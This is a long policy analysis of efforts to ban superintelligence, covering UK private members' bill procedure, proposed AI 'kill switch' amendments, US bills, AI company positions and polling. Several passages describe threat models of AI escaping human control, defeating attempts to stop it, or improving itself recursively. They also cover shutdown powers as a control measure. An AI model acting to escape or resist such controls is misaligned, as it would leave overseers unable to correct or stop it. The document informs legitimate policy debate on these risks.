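| Type of bill | How an MP introduces it | Priority for debate | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot bill | The Commons draws 20 names at random each session | First claim on the first seven Fridays | About a third |
| Ten Minute Rule bill | A short speech, then a decision by the House | Behind the ballot bills | 1 or 2 percent |
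| Presentation bill | The MP gives notice and presents it without a speech | Behind the ballot bills | A few percent at most |

The shares are rough long-run estimates and vary a lot between sessions. More than 60 Ten Minute Rule bills have become law since 1945, less than one a year, though MPs now introduce dozens in a typical session. Ballot bills do better partly because government departments draft small, useful measures and offer them to MPs who have won a place in the ballot, so those bills have ministers' support before they are presented.

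### How a bill fails on a Friday

The Commons sets aside 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills, though it can add more. Debate runs from 9:30 am to 2:30 pm, so these bills share about 65 hours. MPs take them in the order on the day's list. Opponents can "talk out" a bill by keeping the debate going until 2:30, and the bill then has to wait for another Friday.

Supporters can end the debate with a closure motion only if at least 100 MPs vote for it. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies, so a sponsor has to persuade 100 colleagues to stay in Westminster instead. A bill can therefore fail even if most of the MPs present support it.

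At 2:30 a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. Each can still pass its second reading, the first vote on its general principles, if nobody objects. A single MP can stop a bill by calling out "Object", without giving a reason. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) reproduces the official record of a day when this happened to one bill after another, with the objections attributed only to "Hon. Members". An objection that day put off a bill on the safety of multi-storey car parks until September 2025. A bill with the same title was still waiting for a second reading in November 2026, in a new session of Parliament.

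The objection usually comes from a government whip, an MP who manages the governing party's votes, but any MP can object. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a government-backed bill against "upskirting", or secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes. After a public outcry, the government introduced its own version within a week, and it became law the following February.

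### The second reading listed for 13 November

Sobel's bill was 12th of the 28 bills on the UK Parliament's list for 13 November. Chope had 13 of them, including five of the 11 ahead of Sobel's. If MPs had divided the five hours available equally, each bill would have got less than 11 minutes.

The first bill on the list usually takes much of the day. On 13 November, that was the Homes and Planning Bill, which would require planning permission to turn a home into a second or holiday home. UK Parliament's *Homes and Planning Bill* (2026) classes it as a ballot bill, and its sponsor, the Liberal Democrat Andrew George, had supporters in several parties. The bill still stalled, and according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026), George said ministers had blocked it after calling it unnecessary and unworkable.

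Press coverage does not make clear what happened to Sobel's bill that day. It almost certainly was not debated, so it could have passed its second reading only if no MP present objected. The government opposes the bill, so one of its whips probably objected, unless Sobel had already postponed it. As of early December, the bill is probably still waiting for a second reading.

The penalties in ControlAI's draft are too severe for it to count as the kind of modest bill that MPs sometimes let through unopposed. The maximum sentence for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence would be life in prison. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model and order its destruction, unless investigators needed it as evidence. The same penalties would apply to anyone who intentionally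 pursued automated AI research.

Sobel has more time than the American sponsors, whose bill expires in January. The current session of Parliament began in May 2026, and the next is not expected to start before late 2027, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. He can keep choosing new dates while any Fridays remain, but from the eighth Friday, bills that have passed second reading take priority over those that haven't. His bill will lapse when the session ends, because only the government can ask the Commons to carry a bill over to the next one.

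### The stages after second reading

Second reading is the hardest stage for private members' bills because time is short, whereas every government bill since 1986 has passed it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*. A private member's bill that passes second reading can still fail if ministers do not help it.

The government can block a backbencher's bill by refusing to propose a money resolution. Only a minister can propose one, and the Commons must pass it before a committee can approve parts of a bill that would require significant new public spending. In December 2017 the Labour MP Afzal Khan won a second reading for a bill on parliamentary constituencies, but the government refused to propose a money resolution. The committee met every week but could not work through the bill. Sobel's bill would probably need a money resolution too, because officials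 would have to keep a register of computing suppliers and reassess the dangers of AI at least every six months.

The committee would also have to correct an error in the text. ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to ignore the required safety precautions, but the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection. If Parliament passed the draft unchanged, a court might find that the offence carried no penalty.

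The bill would then return to the full Commons for further amendment and a final vote, and go through similar stages in the Lords. A peer could instead introduce the bill in the Lords, where it is easier to get a private member's bill debated, but it would still need time in the Commons afterwards. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced a bill there to create an AI regulator. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed the same month when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

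A government can help a private member's bill become law without supporting it. In 1967 Harold Wilson's government was officially neutral on David Steel's bill to legalise abortion in many circumstances, but gave it extra time, including an all-night sitting. Burnham could likewise give Sobel's bill extra time without adopting the ban as government policy.

### The letter to the prime minister

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, urging him to back it rather than take a neutral position. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also signed.

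The letter's signatories also asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". Treaties do not change UK law by themselves, so Parliament would still have to pass a statute before a court could punish a British developer for breaking a treaty.

About one in 20 members of the two Houses signed. Sobel wrote in July that a larger group, more than 125 parliamentarians, supports ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some of them may be willing to regulate AI without prohibiting superintelligence, but the gap could also be due to the campaign having had more time to collect names for the broader call.

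The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. According to Figueiredo, it was exploring narrower measures that would target national security risks. Keir Starmer's government had been similarly cautious. Lord Leong told peers in February that it would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). Neither position commits ministers to a government bill on AI or rules one out.

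Sobel has also argued for a broader law as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. On 14 September the committee called for an AI bill with a single regulator, stricter duties for riskier systems and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Banning those uses would not stop a company building superintelligence. But a government AI bill would have its own time in the Commons, and Sobel could propose his ban as an amendment.

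### Amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Sobel had already tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that would strengthen the rules protecting essential services, and the data centers they depend on, from cyberattacks. His amendment, proposed in May 2026, would let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security.

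Under the amendment described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data center operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. Before using the shutdown power, the government would give an operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, the operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman.

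The bill evidently left the Commons without the proposed powers, since peers proposed similar ones in the Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called his amendment a "vital safety net" that ministers would use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The peers' proposals could also let a minister close premises (Mondaq, 2026).

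The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power alone, since copies of a model in other countries would keep running, but it is a weaker argument against having the power at all. If someone were using a data center in Britain to attack hospitals, the minister could shut it down without any other country's agreement.

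It is unclear whether the Lords have voted on the amendments since September. Even if peers adopt one, the government can use its Commons majority to remove it. In 2025 the Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. The Commons rejected the amendment each time, and peers eventually settled for a promise of government reports on the subject.

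Backbenchers' proposals are more likely to pass when the government lets its MPs vote freely. In June 2025, the Labour backbencher Tonia Antoniazzi proposed an amendment to a crime bill that would stop the prosecution of women in England and Wales for ending their own pregnancies. Ministers stayed neutral, and the Commons backed it 379–137. An amendment must fit the subject of the bill. A power to shut down data centers fits a cybersecurity bill, but a general prohibition on building superintelligence might not.

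### Why a shutdown power is not a ban

Unlike a ban, the shutdown amendments would let developers keep working until the government issued a shutdown order, as would the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US. The order would apply to a particular data center or system, and the operator could reopen after meeting the safety conditions. Other companies could continue the same research elsewhere.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says the power would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence in the UK. A minister could use it to stop a project before it caused harm. But the minister would first have to find out about the project and conclude that the risk was catastrophic, and might have to defend that conclusion in court against a developer who argued that its model was harmless. No one would face prison under the order for having done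 the work.

A ban would be slower to enforce than a shutdown power, because a prosecution takes months, while a minister with a shutdown power could act within hours. The shutdown amendments would also cover dangerous systems far less capable than superintelligence, including existing models used by criminals. Parliament could reasonably pass both measures or decide it needs only one.

### Parliaments in Canada and Australia

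In countries that inherited the Westminster system, the similar bans ControlAI wants would face much the same problem as Sobel's bill, because the government controls most of the debating time.

Australia banned human cloning in 2002 and Canada did so in 2004, both through government bills. But government support does not always get a bill passed. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a government proposal to regulate high-impact AI systems, lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session while the bill was still in committee.

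Bills from outside the government can pass if ministers allow it. Australia legalised same-sex marriage in 2017 through a bill from Dean Smith, a senator who was not a minister. By then a national postal survey had shown 62 percent support, and the government made time for the vote.

### Proposing a ban in the European Union

Members of the European Parliament cannot introduce a bill as Sobel did. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU legislation. A majority of all the Parliament's members can vote to ask for a proposal, and the Commission must give its reasons if it refuses. Citizens can also petition for a proposal by collecting a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven countries. The Commission must answer the petition but doesn't have to propose the law.

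If the Commission did propose a ban, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, would have to agree on the same text. Council approval normally requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent, so they and any fourth country could block a ban. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

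The AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour and treat them worse as a result. It does not prohibit building superintelligence. The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year, but it cannot add to it on its own. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, which is closer to the British shutdown amendments than to a ban.

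### National bans inside the EU

An EU country that acted alone would probably face a legal challenge. The AI Act sets common rules so that companies can sell AI systems throughout the EU. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. A company could argue that a national ban on superintelligence is such a restriction.

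The government might reply that the Act does not regulate research and testing before a system goes on the market. If so, the country could ban training alone, because the common rules would not cover it. The preamble's mention of "development" counts against this argument, but a preamble only helps courts interpret a law and is not itself binding. A country would find it much harder to ban deployment, which the Act clearly covers.

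EU treaties let a country ask for permission to depart from common rules. A new national measure must rest on new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and must address a problem that is specific to that country and arose after the EU adopted its rules. The risk of superintelligence escaping human control fits none of these conditions well, since it would threaten every country. The government would have to notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the measure.

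A separate directive requires governments to notify the Commission of draft rules on products and online services and wait at least three months before adopting them. A ban on offering an AI system over the internet would very likely count as such a rule. If a government skipped this step, national courts would have to refuse to apply the ban against a company. The directive makes an exception for urgent and unforeseeable threats to public safety, though a government that had debated superintelligence for months might struggle to call the threat unforeseeable.

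National security is the strongest ground for an EU member state to ban advanced AI on its own, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A definition like the one in the British draft, based on serious damage to the security of the state, would help a government justify a ban on this ground. But the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government cannot exempt itself from EU law just by invoking national security, so it would have to show why it needed a complete ban.

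National authorities can also act under existing EU rules. In March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them more control over it. The order relied on privacy law, so it did not restrict how powerful OpenAI's next model could be.

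## Political support and opposition

Congress and Parliament could both enact a ban, but most of the people who control their procedures prefer something milder. In the UK, ministers control the procedures and don't support Sobel's bill. Power is spread more widely in the United States, where the president, AI companies, voters and the sponsors of rival bills all influence what congressional leaders bring to a vote.

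### The White House

Under President Trump's policy, AI companies' cooperation with the government is voluntary. Even Executive Order 14409, his June 2026 order on voluntary model sharing, worried some people who favour light regulation. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warning that classified testing could become a licensing system in practice.

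Trump became more outspoken in September as calls for a slowdown grew. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly, as Common Dreams reports. By "it" he meant "superintelligence", but he adopted that word for AI in general in the same speech, so he may not have meant the much stronger systems that the bill would ban. That leaves him some room to change his position, though he has given little sign of doing so.

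On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Opponents of legislation can argue that the companies are already policing themselves. Supporters can reply that the companies have accepted outside audits in principle, so a law requiring them would add little to what they have agreed to do.

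On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". He had earlier promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, ExecutiveGov reported. None of these steps limits what American companies can build.

The White House has also opposed much weaker rules than a ban. In February 2026 it told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a Utah House committee with no votes against but died in the Senate. The White House may have objected partly to states regulating AI, since the administration wants one national policy.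 Still, it is very unlikely to accept a federal ban with prison terms when it opposed a reporting requirement in a state run by its own party.

Despite opposition to the bill, its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting state senator in June with 69.5 percent of the vote. One state primary is weak evidence, but it suggests that Republicans can disagree with Trump about AI and survive politically. This matters because a national ban would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

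### The argument about China

The most common objection to a national ban is that it would give China the lead in AI, because an American statute would bind American developers while Chinese companies could continue. On this argument, if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military or economic advantage, a US ban would make an authoritarian government more likely to gain it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this as one reason for opposing a halt. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he wrote in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

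Supporters of a ban reply that nobody would gain an advantage by being first to build a system that nobody can control. This argument is stronger for superintelligence than for the pause, which would stop work on less powerful models that people probably can control and that have obvious military uses. It also depends on what the Chinese government believes, because Chinese leaders might build superintelligence if they thought, even wrongly, that they could control it.

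The US bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate. But Congress cannot make China agree, and it has little power to make a president negotiate seriously. The domestic ban would also apply even if the talks failed. Congress could address the objection that the ban might bind the United States but not China by delaying it until the president certified that China had adopted a similar law, but either government could then block the ban by doing nothing.

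The United States can impose export controls on AI chips without China's consent. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. But the Trump administration has been loosening these controls. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

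If Tencent's 150,000 chips were as fast as the H100 and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, together they would perform 6 × 10^19 operations a second and could complete the training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations described in Section 3 in about 56 hours. Approving sales on that scale makes it hard to argue against a US pause on the grounds that China would catch up. Defenders of the sales usually answer that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Chinese chipmakers, who would use the revenue to improve.

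Congress now seems more willing to restrict chips than to restrict American developers. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties want to add export controls to the annual defense bill, and both Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have expressed support. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Such controls would probably slow Chinese developers but not stop them. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls.

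Trump has also begun talks with China about AI. After his September summit with President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks weaken the claim that China would never discuss limits on AI, but neither government has promised to stop any AI development.

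Supporters and opponents of a ban on advanced AI can both cite the history of biological weapons. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. So a country can renounce a technology first and negotiate afterwards. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. An AI treaty might be easier to check, because large training runs need a lot of electricity and chips, at least until better methods make much smaller runs dangerous.

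### Industry spending on lobbying and elections

Meta spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover all the issues they lobby on, including taxes and child safety. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so outsiders can't tell how much they spend on stopping a ban.

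AI companies and investors that oppose strict regulation spend far more on elections than those that support safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By early 2026, Meta had put another $65 million into its own political groups, which focus on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic opposes a ban, so its money does not go towards one.

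Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a political fund set up by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. She lost the primary, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Porter might have lost anyway, but spending like this can also influence politicians it doesn't target, because they see what happened to a colleague and decide the issue isn't worth the risk.

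The method may work less well for AI, because voters care more about AI than they ever did about cryptocurrency. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, over half of respondents called AI and data centers a major influence on their vote. A politician who fears both the industry's money and angry voters has a reason to support some regulation, but probably a bill that the largest companies would accept.

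### What the AI companies support

Several AI companies now say they want to slow down, and some want Congress to require it, but no leading developer supports a statutory ban on superintelligence.

Anthropic has moved furthest towards binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which goes beyond Trump's executive order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

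- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait.
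- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until its safety measures had improved to match.

A waiting period could slow the use of AI to improve AI, but would not stop it. If a company needs 60 days to build a better model with the help of the last one, it could produce about six generations a year with no wait, three with a 60-day wait after each, and between two and three with a 90-day wait. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI said these periods were still too short and that the industry could get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams.

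Amodei's case against a ban is only partly about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also says he believes the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, rather than being fixed. If he is right, a ban would give up large benefits to avoid a danger that good engineering could make very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts much of this for today's models but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

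Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is probably the halt that news outlets reported around the time of Sanders's December speech. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so they do not commit it to anything permanent.

Critics also point to Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override certain state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Supporting it seems inconsistent with Anthropic's June paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which the company opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. Amodei now says that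 passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying in the next Congress will show how seriously to take them.

OpenAI's position has changed more. In its June 2026 blueprint, it called for mandatory testing of the most capable models but opposed letting the government block their release. On 9 September it said voluntary commitments were no longer enough and called for binding safety requirements, including independent assessments and mandatory incident reports, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. Later that month it paused training of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

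OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. It said developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved, so OpenAI is describing conditions for building superintelligence, and its position is further from the sponsors' than the quotation suggests. OpenAI proposes shared standards among developers but does not name a statute or a regulator to enforce them.

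OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The calculation takes the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + ... + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower. A regulator could calculate perplexity with little computation, but the result depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into pieces. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, and a statute based on perplexity would need to include such tests too.

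NDTV reports that critics close to the White House say companies such as OpenAI want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI responds that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open ones. The criticism makes more sense for testing and licensing requirements, which large companies can afford more easily, than for a ban, which would cost them the most.

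### The benefits a ban could cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually opposes restrictions on new technology, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits. Patients whom a better drug might have saved would die, and nobody could identify them. Legislators hear much more often from people harmed by a technology than from people who would have benefited from one that was never developed.

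How much society would lose from a ban depends on whether AI's benefits require superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its creators a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train. That is about one three-thousandth of the threshold for the pause in the US bill. Developers could keep building specialised medical systems of that size, as long as the systems had none of the bill's precursor characteristics.

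But ITIF's objection is stronger for general-purpose models, because the same models that answer customers' questions now help scientists write code, read papers and plan experiments, and the pause would stop developers from improving them. A two-year pause would delay some discoveries by up to two years, while a permanent ban would give up whatever only superintelligence could achieve. Supporters of the ban would accept that loss because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, and their disagreement with opponents is about how likely that is.

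### Scientists and employees who support a ban

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to develop modern AI, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. People who share their concern argue that developers do not know how to ensure that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue the goals its designers intended. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they might not get a second try with a system that could defeat any attempt to stop it.

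Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make a related argument against approving models one by one. They say regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is an argument against both Amodei's proposals and the licensing system that would follow the pause in the US bill. It gives much stronger support to the bill's permanent ban.

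Some current and former employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill and said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

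These employees know the technology and have a financial interest in their companies' success, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss. But they are a small, self-selected group, and most of their colleagues have not endorsed a ban. In a broader survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more. The median estimate was 5 percent in most versions of the question. Someone could reasonably accept those figures and still prefer strict regulation to a ban.

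### How wording changes the polls

Many people tell pollsters they support restrictions on superintelligence, but how many do so depends on the options they are given. The table compares surveys by the Future of Life Institute, YouGov (for ControlAI) and Gallup. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign for such restrictions. All three surveys took place before the break-ins of July 2026.

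| Survey | Sample and date | Proposal or statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Developers must prove a system is safe before releasing it | 87% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | Same sample | Ban AI systems that can escape their environment | 75% |
| YouGov for ControlAI | Same sample | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |
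| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| Gallup | Same sample | It is important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% |

The British results are the most useful because the same people answered all three questions. Support was 27 points lower for a ban on development than for a safety test before release. A majority still favoured the ban, but more than a quarter of the sample favoured the test and not the ban.

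The 64 percent in the American survey combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would accept it once scientists had shown it was safe. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill matches the first view, and the October 2025 statement is closer to the second. Gallup's results show why the China argument works. Large majorities wanted both slower, safer development and an American lead, and Gallup did not ask people to choose between them.

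Poll results can also change when the question mentions supporters and opponents. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, and about 60 percent supported a pause. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also told about 2,400 people that other experts disagreed, and 51 percent supported a pause while 25 percent opposed it. Support would probably fall further during a campaign with months of advertising about China and lost jobs, unless another serious incident raised it.

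The November exit poll is more recent and is a better guide for politicians to what decides votes. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) also reports that voters signaled that they were unhappy about AI. But the poll combined AI with data centers, so it cannot distinguish voters who feared human extinction from those who feared higher electricity bills.

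### The votes on data centers

The local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026 are poor evidence of support for a ban, because voters there were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure. People who use chatbots every day may still not want a data center near their homes, and blocking one does very little for people who fear superintelligence if the company builds it in the next county instead.

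Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. If enough communities refused data centers, companies would have less computing power and might train large models more slowly. But a local government usually decides what someone can build on a piece of land, and it has no practical way to limit how capable a model becomes.

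Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data center moratorium would unite these voters with people who fear AI itself, because it makes lower bills and community consent conditions for new construction. That gives it a larger potential following than the superintelligence ban. But the coalition could easily break up, because a company that paid for its own power plant and built far from any town would satisfy most of the neighbours without reducing the danger from AI.

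### The narrower bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The ban's sponsors want it to come first. Progressives see it as a priority for both Congress and Democratic presidential candidates (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Other Democrats have their own plans, and the party has not settled who will handle AI legislation. As of October, Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

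A weaker law can lead to a ban or take its place. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Public concern about fallout faded, underground tests continued for decades, and a treaty banning all tests has still not come into force. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, governments first agreed to halve their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, then agreed three years later to phase them out completely, partly because industry had found substitutes. AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models, so supporters of a ban have more reason to worry about the nuclear example.

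The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Nathaniel Moran, also helps lead a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The bill could help a later ban, because officials would learn how to find dangerous models and switch them off. It could also take the place of a ban, because legislators who had voted for it could tell worried voters that the government was ready to act. The emergency power would work only if the government noticed the danger in time.

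Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in those areas, except to protect children.

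That restriction on state laws is now the main point of dispute. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argues that differing state rules are hardest on small companies. Fiefia says states need to be able to respond quickly because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan is rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also make companies disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

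Trahan's version would help supporters of a ban more than the original would. Congress could learn from audits how close companies were to automating AI research, and more incident reports might persuade undecided members. But the rewrite removes much of what would attract Trump, who wants to limit state AI laws, and losing Obernolte's support would make Republican votes harder to win. If the bill passed, it would probably reduce pressure for a ban for a while, because Congress would want to see the audits first.

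Casar also plans a short bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. On the September press call, he had already called it a critical target of the full ban. A separate bill could leave out the pause, the new department and the disputed definition of superintelligence, but it would still have to define how much AI research a system may legally do. It could use the "material autonomy" test in ControlAI's British draft as a model. Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people, so Anthropic might accept a bill that banned only that.

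A bill that narrow would let companies use AI for most of the work as long as people stayed involved. A stricter bill would disrupt how companies already develop models, and they would fight it much harder. Many researchers think recursive self-improvement is the fastest route to superintelligence, so even a short law could achieve much of what Sanders and Casar want. Congress would still need a separate law to prohibit companies from reaching superintelligence more slowly with human researchers.

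## What courts can order, with and without a statute

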